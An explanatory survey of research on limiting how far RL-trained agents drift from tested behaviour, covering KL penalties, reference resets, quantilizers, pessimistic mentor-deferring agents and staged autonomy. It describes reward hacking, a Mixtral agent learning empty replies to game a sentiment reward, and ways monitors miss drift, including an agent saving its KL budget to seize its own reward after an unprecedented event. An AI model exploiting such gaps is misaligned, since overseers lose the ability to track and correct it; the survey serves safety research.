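Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, studied why agents deteriorate when they train repeatedly on a small set of long tasks. They use "policy drift" to mean that the distribution the agent samples from moves away from the one its update assumes. This is different from the agent's distance from a tested version, which is also called drift, and an agent could have little of one and a lot of the other.

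They identify four causes:

- With nothing tying the agent to its starting behaviour, repeated practice narrows its choices.
- When the agent splits one batch of attempts into several updates, the later updates use data from a policy that has already changed.
- Averaging the training loss within each attempt first gives less weight to each action in a long attempt, which favours short ones.
- Rewards for partial success can pull the agent towards partial success instead of the goal.

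Their training method, CANOPY, addresses each cause. It adds a light penalty for distance from the original model, makes one update per batch, counts every token equally, and rewards only complete success. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps. The agent made 32 attempts at each task before each of 90 updates. Its success rate on a separate set of test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%.

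PPO's clipping never took effect during this run. With one update per batch, the agent calculates its gradient before its policy has changed, so the ratio of new to old action probabilities is exactly 1. The logged KL divergence was therefore zero at all 90 updates, even as the agent's success rate more than tripled, and an overseer using it to measure drift would have missed the change. Any limit on how far each update moved the agent came from the learning rate and the light penalty.

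In a comparison run, Pu and colleagues split each batch into two updates. The success rate was 17.4 points lower than with one update per batch, and the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, ended at 0.036 instead of 0.217. The policy narrowed this severely even though clipping, the limit on each update, affected less than 0.3% of tokens at any point. They warn that the split also doubled the number of updates and made each gradient noisier, so they can't say that outdated data caused the lower success rate. They trained each variant only once.

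In this training, each update took 28 minutes on average on 64 processors, and the whole run took 42 hours. At that speed, an agent inspected once a day would go through about 51 updates between inspections.

### Adjusting training when drift appears

A different approach is to let the agent train freely until a monitor detects a problem. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a language model that learns from a reward model with three separate dimensions of quality, roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

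Their monitor calculates what share of the variation in scores across eight answers to each prompt comes from each dimension. Drift here means the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training. It rises when the answers begin to differ mainly along one dimension, which the researchers treat as a sign that the model is exploiting the reward. Drift doesn't measure how far the policy has moved, since it would remain zero if variation doubled along all three dimensions.

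When drift exceeds 0.2, a controller lowers the weight of the dominant dimension and raises the weights of the others. Suppose the shares start equal and become 80%, 10% and 10%. Drift is then 0.46, and one correction cuts the dominant dimension's weight to 0.45 times its normal value and raises the other two weights to 1.27 times theirs. The controller also multiplies the penalty for distance from a reference model by 1.5, and relaxes both changes once drift falls.

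The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without the controller and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each version's answers with a standard set. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won, adjusted for answer length, when trained with the larger of their two reward models.

| Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
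| On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

The controller seems to prevent a late decline, although the model did about 2 points better without it at epoch 2. Its effect at epoch 3 is harder to explain. The controller acts only when drift crosses 0.2, and drift at the end of that epoch was 0.11 with the controller off and 0.03 with it on. Drift must have crossed 0.2 earlier in the run for the controller to have made any difference, but the end-of-epoch figures don't show whether it did.

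Umer and colleagues' default threshold of 0.2 gave the best score of those they tried. With a stricter threshold of 0.05, the model won 52.44% of comparisons after three epochs, slightly less than with no controller. They attribute this to the controller undoing useful learning as well as harmful learning. They do not guarantee that the controller will settle down, and poor settings could make it swing back and forth. Crossing the threshold does not pause training or alert anyone.

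## Tying the agent to its starting behaviour

TRPO and PPO compare each new policy only with the one just before it, so the total change over many updates has no limit. A developer can instead keep a frozen copy of the tested version as a reference model and give the agent a penalty, called the KL penalty, for moving away from it.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty to train GPT-2, an early language model, on a reward learned from people's choices between texts. They replaced the plain reward r with

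R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, and β is the number of reward points deducted per nat of drift. The average penalty over the model's own answers is β KL(π ‖ π₀). Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to keep the answers varied and coherent, and to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the learned reward was valid. The penalty depends on how far the model has moved since training began, although they did not intend it to give overseers time.

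### Where the penalty stops the agent

For a single prompt, the agent maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

subject to its probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β ( ln [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

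Since λ is the same for every answer, ln π(y) must equal ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. The best policy is therefore

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The RLHF Book reaches the same result by rewriting the objective as β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

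Suppose an act has an initial probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, while every other act earns 0. At the optimum, the odds of the act are e^(1/β) times their initial value.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final probability | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

The effect of β is far from linear. Halving it from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the probability of the act from 22% to 89%. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β that suits one reward may be far too weak for another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this problem with a reward taken from how training had changed a teacher model. The reward's scale depended on the teacher's own KL penalty, which no one could recover from the finished model, so no single β could be set in advance for every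 pair of teacher and student.

The coefficient determines where training ends, but not how fast the agent gets there. If the agent learns by natural gradient with step size α, each update in this example raises the log-odds of the act (the logarithm of its odds) by

α (1 − β × rise so far)

The penalty has no effect on the first update, however large β is, because the rise so far is zero. With β at 0.2, the act passes 50% after 24 updates if α is 0.5, and after about 250 if α is 0.05. It settles at 60% in both cases. The agent leaves its tested behaviour at full speed and slows down only as it approaches the endpoint.

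Training may also stop well before then. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward available at each distance from the original model. They found that policies trained on two million answers fell significantly short of that estimate, though longer training largely closed the gap.

### What the software actually penalises

The formula for the endpoint assumes that the software applies the penalty as written, but common software does not. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways of estimating KL divergence from a model's own answers. K1 is the log ratio ln(π/π₀). K3 is π₀/π − 1 − ln(π₀/π), which has the same average but is less noisy. A developer can subtract either from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimises.

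Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. K1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it adds noise without pulling the agent back. K3 in the reward led to training collapse. K3 in the loss, which the widely used method GRPO made popular, trained stably, but its gradient is also biased. When Shah and colleagues trained two language models on maths problems, settings with unbiased gradients gave better results on both maths and other tasks.

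The bias matters for a limit on new behaviour. Token by token, the average gradient of K3 in the loss works out to be that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the direction that is less sensitive to what an agent has begun to do. For an agent whose whole answer is one token, the example above then has different endpoints:

| β | Penalty as written | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
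| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

With β at 0.5, even an act that began with a probability of one in a million would end near 50% if training ever sampled it. Under the penalty as written, it would end at about seven in a million. An overseer therefore can't tell from β alone how far an agent will drift.

### Holding the agent at a set distance

Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original. In some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β after each update to reach it:

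e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β (1 + 0.1e)

As in PPO's adaptive version, β rises when the distance is above its target and falls when it is below, but the distance is now measured from the original model. The target was 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. The clip function limits each change in β to 2%, so doubling β takes about 35 updates.

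An agent can still move too far from its starting behaviour when it is penalised for doing so. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive KL control in which the reward began to fall midway through training, because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but moved much further from its starting behaviour.

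If its target rose on a schedule, the controller could control how fast the agent moves away from its starting behaviour. This is an inference from how the controller works, not an established safety practice. Suppose a developer allows 10 nats of drift after 30 days. If the target rose by a third of a nat each day, an agent moving in a straight line would cover 71% of the distance in the first 15 days, because KL divergence grows with the square of distance. A steady pace would require a target of 10(t/30)² nats on day t, which is 0.01 nats after one day and 2.5 after 15.

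Overseers could also freeze the target while they investigated a problem. This would stop the agent from moving further from its starting behaviour, but the agent could still replace one new habit with another at the same distance.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues used a rising limit in an experiment, though not for oversight. They had first tried a fixed penalty per token, but once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all.

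The researchers replaced the penalty with a fixed budget of nats for each conversation. For every token, the network sets the share of the remaining budget to use, starting at about one-sixteenth. The software then blends the agent's proposed distribution with the reference model's in the proportion that uses that amount. Over the first three million steps of training, the researchers raised the budget linearly from zero to either 10 or 20 nats.

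A related suggestion from 2026 is to switch back to the tested model during a task whenever the updated agent's accumulated divergence from it passes a threshold.

### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference model eventually holds back learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training on verifiable rewards, such as whether a maths answer is correct, stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty dominates the objective. To address this, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the agent. Researchers call this a reference reset, although the agent does not return to an earlier state.

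NVIDIA used the same technique in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with β at only 0.0001 and K3 in the loss. The researchers reset the reference when scores on a validation set fell sharply or stopped improving. Late in the first of eight runs, training became unstable and scores declined, but they rose again after a reset. Over the whole process, the model gained an average of 14.7% on maths benchmarks and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

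Each reset gives the agent a fresh allowance of drift. If every stage runs until it reaches its endpoint, k stages at the same β lead to the same policy as a single stage at β/k. The 1% act from the earlier example would develop as follows with β at 0.5 throughout:

| Stage | Probability of the act | Drift from the stage's reference, in nats | Drift from the initial policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
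| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 4.56 |

The agent never moves more than 0.42 nats from its current reference, yet it ends where a single stage with β at 0.1 would have taken it. An overseer who watched only the distance from the current reference would think the last stage was the safest.

Developers have good reason to use resets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared them with keeping the original reference and cutting the penalty to β/i in round i. In theory both lead to the same policies, but resets gave better results. The paper attributes this to each new reference keeping the policy near behaviour that scored well in the previous round, which a weaker penalty towards the old reference does not do.

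*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses training that resets the reference to the current policy in every round. The penalty then limits only the change within each round, much as TRPO's constraint limits each update.

Resets could still be useful for oversight if each one required approval. People would test the agent at the end of a stage before making it the new reference. They would also need to keep the original tested version and measure drift from it, because nothing else in the method limits total drift. NVIDIA's researchers reset the reference when learning stalled, but if the penalty is meant as a safety limit, a stall might mean that the limit is working.

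### Rare acts and quantilizers

A KL limit protects an agent's average behaviour much better than it protects against rare acts. Raising an act from one in a million episodes to 1% of episodes costs only

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats per episode

An agent that runs 10,000 episodes a day would go from performing the act once every 100 days to performing it 100 times a day. If each episode is 500 tokens long, the KL divergence from this change averages less than 0.0002 nats per token. Even a very tight KL limit would offer little protection if a single occurrence could do serious damage.

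A penalty with a fixed β can be stricter than a limit on total KL. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy never multiplies an action's probability by more than e^(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5. This ceiling disappears if a controller is free to lower β. It also rises from 7.4 to 22,026 over five training stages if the reference policy is reset to the current policy between stages.

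*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the quantilizer, a design by MIRI's Jessica Taylor with an explicit ceiling of this kind. Taylor was concerned about agents that maximise a goal which omits something people care about. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash.

A quantilizer ranks its initial policy's possible actions from best to worst, and samples only from the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the initial probability. If q is 0.01, it samples from the best 1% of what the initial policy would do. It divides the initial probability of each action in that group by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

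A quantilizer can restrict rare acts much more tightly than a KL limit does. With q at 0.01, its KL divergence from the initial policy is at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million act to at most one in 10,000. A KL limit of 4.6 nats would let the probability of the same act rise to about 38%. The quantilizer's average harm is also at most 100 times that of the initial policy, even when it includes harms that nobody has identified.

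The ceiling applies when the agent makes a single choice among complete plans. An agent that used q = 0.5 at each of ten successive steps could make a sequence of actions 1,024 times as likely as it was under the initial policy. A quantilizer also needs an initial policy that rarely does harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where trusted distributions come from.

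A strict ceiling also blocks useful learning. If a coding agent initially solved a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could solve it at most 1% of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that methods that make an agent optimise less strongly will significantly reduce its performance, because they restrict all its planning and actions. It does not expect the benefits to justify that loss.

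### When the reference model is an imitator

Any limit on distance from a reference model also depends on what that model might do. Language models start out imitating human text, and Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitator is a poor reference for a capable agent. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because its data can't rule it out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

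Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced its data, and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. For any program that predicts people's behaviour, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and pursues maximum reward afterwards.
2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant is only slightly longer. An extra 20 bits reduce its weight by a factor of about a million.
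3. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two programs, so the variant keeps its share of the weight.
4. Once the event happens, an agent can behave as the variant predicts. With those 20 bits, this costs at most 13.9 nats in total, however long the agent goes on, because the imitator soon comes to expect the new behaviour.

The agent can imitate people until a simple event occurs that has never happened before, and save its whole KL budget for that moment. More data would barely help, because new events of this kind keep occurring. If the agent could get close to the maximum reward only by taking control of its own reward, it could do that within a moderate KL budget, even if no person in the data would ever have done so.

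Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original model wrote the student's. The reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. When the limit on divergence from the original model was 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages, and the student's replies were empty too. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, after which the original model predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same strategy with moderate success.

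GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. When conversations were twice as long but the KL budget stayed the same, silence was about as common with 10 nats and more common with 20, even though the average KL per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend watching total KL rather than KL per token.

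With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, so the agent's behaviour had probably moved more than 10 nats from that of the people Mixtral imitates.

The evidence covers only part of the theory. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, and the experiment did not test whether strategies with near-maximum reward are generally simple. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain, but no one yet knows how to build a practical version.

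Their result also matters for an agent tied to its own tested version, because testers see only a sample of what that version might do. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 96% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 episodes, but a budget of 10 nats per episode would let the agent make that behaviour routine.

### Reward overoptimisation

Early users of the penalty mainly wanted to prevent overoptimisation, in which a model's measured reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied this with two reward models. A "gold" model stood in for people's real preferences, and a less accurate "proxy" supplied the reward for training. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, following the curve

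gold score = d (a − b ln d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. If a were 1 and b were 0.4, the gold score would peak at about 20 nats and fall back to zero at about 148 nats.

The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance. It only made the score level off earlier, much as stopping training would. The gap between proxy and gold scores was larger with the penalty, so the researchers set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. A KL penalty can therefore limit how far a model drifts, but this study gives no reason to think that it makes a given amount of drift safer.

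*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. The same curve fitted GPT-4's ratings of the answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The benefit of reference resets suggests that the choice of reference can affect quality.

### Who still uses the penalty

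Training on verifiable rewards has weakened the case for the penalty, because a program that checks a maths answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, gives this as the main reason why developers often omit it. He adds that the models in one such project, Tülu 3, could learn maths without getting worse at other tasks. Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 vary:

| Recipe | KL penalty towards a reference model | Reason |
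|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Kept | Part of its GRPO objective |
| NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-weight model (2025) | Kept at 0.0001, with resets | Stable training and varied answers |
| CANOPY (2026) | Kept, but light | To stop the agent's choices from narrowing |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Dropped | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | None | Not given |
| TMax (2026) | Dropped | Higher reward |

Some researchers wanted to remove the penalty because models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason step by step. NVIDIA's report suggests that this often applies to models with no earlier fine-tuning, whereas NVIDIA started from a model that could already reason coherently.

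TMax is a recipe for training agents that operate a computer's command line. According to the RLHF Book, it omits the penalty for departing from the starting behaviour because a small penalty lowered the reward, although it also made training collapses less severe. TMax's training became less stable when tasks ran past ten turns.

These recipes are for training before release, and their developers chose them for performance. An agent that learned after release under the Kimi recipe would have no reference model, so overseers would need to add one to track its drift, which they could do without slowing its learning. The RLHF Book shows a training run of OLMo, an open model, in which β was zero but the software still logged the KL divergence from the reference over about a million attempts.

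## Making the agent ask a human before it does something new

A KL penalty constrains an agent by the same rule in every situation, and nobody has to approve its actions. Other designs put a person or a trusted program in charge at first and reduce that involvement only as the agent learns.

### Handing over control by degrees

The simplest design mixes a supervisor's policy with the learner's. Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019), in *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, trained simulated robots that carried out

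k × (supervisor's action) + (1 − k) × (learner's action)

The supervisor is an existing controller that does the job reasonably well. Its share, k, starts near 1 and falls towards 0. The researchers also use k in training, multiplying the push from reward by 1 − k and the push to copy the supervisor by k, so a new learner mostly copies.

The schedule for k sets how fast the learner takes over. In a test with a simulated lunar lander, Zhang and colleagues cut k by 6% of its current value every four episodes, so the supervisor's share fell to about 48% after 48 episodes and just under 1% after 300. With cuts of 1%, the same handover would have taken about 1,840 episodes.

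Each cut in k changes the robot's behaviour at once, even if the learner has learned nothing since the last cut. The lander's score dropped sharply when k fell below 0.47, and then recovered. A second network, the pioneer, prevented this drop by training in advance for the next value of k. Suppose the supervisor outputs a thrust of 0.5 and the learner outputs 0.9. When k is 0.5, the lander uses 0.7. If k fell to 0.47 with the same learner, the thrust would rise to 0.712. The pioneer learns to output about 0.877, which keeps the thrust at 0.7, and then replaces the learner. With the pioneer, the average score stayed above 200, the score that counts as a successful landing. The lander still crashed occasionally, as it did under the supervisor alone.

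In the general version of the method, k falls only when the robot reaches a target score. A robot that learns fast therefore takes over quickly, so overseers have the least time in the cases where they most need it. Overseers could add a minimum interval between reductions in k.

A more basic weakness of mixing is that the supervisor has the same share of control in strange situations as in familiar ones. Averaging two sensible actions can also produce a bad one. If the supervisor steers left around a tree and the learner steers right, averaging their actions may send the vehicle straight into it. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* (Nazari, Jahani and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the learner within a fixed KL distance of a teacher, so the teacher's influence never fades.

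### An agent that plans for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that turns to a mentor according to what it doesn't know, without any fixed schedule. The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent earns rewards between 0 and 1, and works as follows:

1. It starts with a set of world models. Each one predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's whole history and its next action. Each has a weight, the probability that it is the true one, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule.
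2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total. β is the pessimism parameter.
3. It finds the lowest reward that any of these models predicts for each plan, and prefers the plan for which this worst case is best.
4. Before acting, it picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the worst case of its own best plan by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best worst case is zero.

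Suppose the agent has three world models, with weights of 90%, 7% and 3%. A familiar plan earns 0.6 under all of them. A new plan earns 0.9 under the first two and nothing under the third. An ordinary agent would expect about 0.87 from the new plan and choose it. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent would choose it too, because the first two models cover 97% of the weight. With β at 0.98, the pessimistic agent must include the third model, so the new plan's worst case is zero and the agent chooses the familiar plan.

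If the mentor would earn 0.8 in the sampled world and the random amount is equally likely to be anything up to 2, the agent has a 10% chance of deferring. The agent avoids the new plan rather than asking permission for it, and lets the mentor act when the mentor might do better.

Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who instead watches and intervenes may fail to recognise a harmful sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never have carried out.

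### The guarantee about unprecedented events

The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that a program can recognise it from the agent's history within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, by an action the mentor did not choose, is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

Here μ is the true world model and w(μ) is its initial weight. The proof introduces a second model, μ_E, which matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the initial weight of μ_E divided by that of μ, so the bound equals (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

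Until E happens, both models predict the same things, so no evidence can favour one over the other and the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The true model's weight is also unlikely to fall far. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore has to keep μ_E in its set. Any plan that causes E next then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or defers. The twin model makes the agent cautious here, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues used similar models in their 2024 work on imitators to show how an unprecedented event could release an agent from its limits.

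The result's great strength is that nobody has to describe the harmful event in advance. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If μ_E has an initial weight of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. The bound also covers only one event at a time, and at that β it offers no protection against events whose twin model has a weight below one in 100 million. This gap is partly unavoidable, because every long sequence of actions is new in some respect and an agent that avoided all novelty could do nothing.

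Cohen and Hutter also prove that the chance of deferring tends to zero, while the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. They don't say how quickly either happens, so an overseer could not use this result to plan staffing. They know of no finite performance bound for agents in such general environments.

Pessimism doesn't keep the agent close to the mentor's habits either. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it comes to choose heads more than half the time. If it eventually chose only heads, it would drift from the mentor by 0.69 nats per choice, even though it never took an action that the mentor hadn't taken.

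All of this assumes that the agent's models of the world include the true world and its models of mentors include the true mentor. A set containing every computable world would make the first assumption safe, but then no one could calculate the weights. The agent is practical only when its set of models is very simple, and a simple set may well leave out the true world.

### Imitating a person and asking when unsure

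*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies similar caution to an agent that has no reward and only tries to act as a person would. The agent keeps a weighted set of models of the person and updates the weights whenever the person acts. It ranks the models by weight and considers a model only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks the person to choose the action instead.

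Suppose it takes two models seriously:

| | Left | Right | Stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the person | 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Second model of the person | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| The imitator's own choice | 50% | 30% | 0% | 80% |

The imitator asks 20% of the time. It never stops without asking, because the person might never stop. If it asks and the person answers "stop", it drops the first model and can then stop without asking. A smaller α keeps more models under consideration, so the imitator asks more often and takes over more slowly.

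If the set of models includes the true model of the person, the imitator is never more likely than the person to choose a given action itself. Even counting the times it asks the person, no action is more than twice as likely at any one step as it would be if the person were acting alone. A quantilizer with q at 0.5 has the same limit, but the imitator's limit falls towards the person's probability as it asks less.

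The bound on queries is

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where θ is the probability of asking at each step, |A| is the number of possible actions, and w is the initial weight of the true model. Since the sum over all time is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often, though it may never stop. The true model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, so developers need α to be well below w. Unfortunately, they don't know w, and Cohen and colleagues have no general way to estimate it.

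One test of the method used an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of her. A client would leave if there was clear evidence that the recommendations no longer matched their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of them.

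The proven bound is far weaker than this performance. If all the models start with equal weight, it only limits the sum of θ³ in this example to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The half-million models also included an exact model of the travel agent, which was possible because the researchers invented her. They acknowledge that any computer model of a real person will be somewhat wrong.

A further theorem limits harm over the imitator's whole life. If an event would be unlikely enough with the person in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator. In practice, this only covers things the person would never do. With two possible actions, a w of 0.01, an α of 0.001 and only 1,000 steps, the theorem gives no information unless the person's own chance of causing the event is below about one in 10 to the power of 734,000.

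Answering the agent's questions can also be tiresome for the person, who may have to be available indefinitely. In one earlier method the paper reviews, the agent starts asking when the estimated error passes a threshold and stops only when the error falls below a second, lower threshold. The person is interrupted less often but gets more questions in total.

### Teaching an agent when to ask

More recent designs give up the general guarantees so that they can run on language models. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that learns when to ask. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the layer chooses to "play" or "ask". At the same time, the overseer chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the choices are "ask" and "oversee", the overseer can approve the action, replace it or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the action goes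 ahead.

In Overman and Bayati's model, the overseer can't override an agent that acts without asking. They chose this to study why an agent would defer when nobody can force it to. They prove that if the agent gains from acting more independently, the overseer is no worse off. The proof requires that asking reduces the agent's reward and that the two sides' incentives form a potential game, in which any change in a player's expected reward from changing its own policy equals the change in a single shared quantity. The researchers leave it to the designer to set rewards and penalties that meet these conditions.

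In a simple grid world, the original agent's route crossed lava that had appeared after its training. The overseer didn't know the goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The pair learned to ask and oversee near the lava and to leave the agent alone elsewhere, and the agent completed its task without a violation. Overman and Bayati then trained two language models with 30 billion weights each, one as the agent's layer and one as the overseer. The tasks involved risky use of software tools, such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. They report fewer safety violations, and that the agent asked mostly at risky decisions.

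Both tests show that an agent can learn when to ask, but the underlying agent was frozen and no person took part. The layer also learns from penalties for violations, so it has to experience the harm or a simulation of it, whereas the pessimistic agent is designed to avoid a harm that has never happened.

### Widening autonomy one skill at a time

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026), of the company Pheo, describe an agent that learns from a particular professional. Each skill is controlled separately, so the agent can be independent at one while still drafting for review at another.

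| Stage | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watch, with no output | Do the work while the agent watches |
| Sandbox | Write drafts in isolation | Review every draft |
| Draft | Prepare outputs for use | Approve each one before it has any outside effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill alone | Step in when there is an exception |

To leave the sandbox, the agent needs a correction rate that is below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If a quality scorer is available, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. A person then has to authorise the promotion, and the system records the decision. The system automatically demotes the agent if corrections become too frequent or its inputs look too unfamiliar. The promotion rule needs at least four review periods of data, so the length of a period limits how fast the agent can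 gain autonomy.

Weber and Taneja recognise that a falling correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Suppose the share of faulty outputs stays at 20%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the faults at first and 40% later will record correction rates of 16% and then 8%. If the limit is 10%, the skill qualifies for promotion without having improved. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors to test the reviewer. The problem may be worse at the autonomous stage, where nobody reviews every output and the automatic checks have to catch more of the faults.

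Corrections first go into a memory that the agent consults, where they take effect within hours and people can remove them. They change the model's weights only once enough have accumulated. Weber and Taneja do not specify how many are enough.

Their pilot study tested other parts of the system. A language model scored answers to 40 to 60 prompts on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical. The average score was 0.717 when the agent could only look up the professional's material, and 0.957 after a structured introduction to the professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of producing answers. The study used a single collection of material and reports no confidence intervals. No agent earned or lost a promotion during the study, so it provides no evidence on whether the stages slow an agent down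 safely.

### Can an imitator keep learning?

An agent that asks a person can learn what the person would do, but developers may want it to do more than copy that person. Steven Byrnes and the alignment researcher Cole Wyeth have argued about whether it could do more and still be an imitator.

The argument began with a proposal by Wyeth, in which a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI under rules meant to make bad advice harmless. A new system learns to imitate the person and adviser together, takes the person's place, and gets a smarter adviser of its own. Wyeth relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

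Byrnes objects that imitation captures a snapshot of a person but not the way people work out new things over weeks and months, so each round of imitation would lose a great deal of ability. Developers could restore the ability by adding a system for continual learning, but the result would no longer be purely an imitator, so an argument that imitators are safe would no longer cover it. He gives the example of an agent that learns Pac-Man by imitating players who are kind to the ghosts, and says it will soon stop being kind if it then trains to get a higher score.

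Wyeth replies that he doesn't want to add a second objective. People learn, so a sufficiently faithful imitation of a person would also learn the way people do. He expects this to require better algorithms, but thinks the obstacles are similar to those language model developers already face with continual learning.

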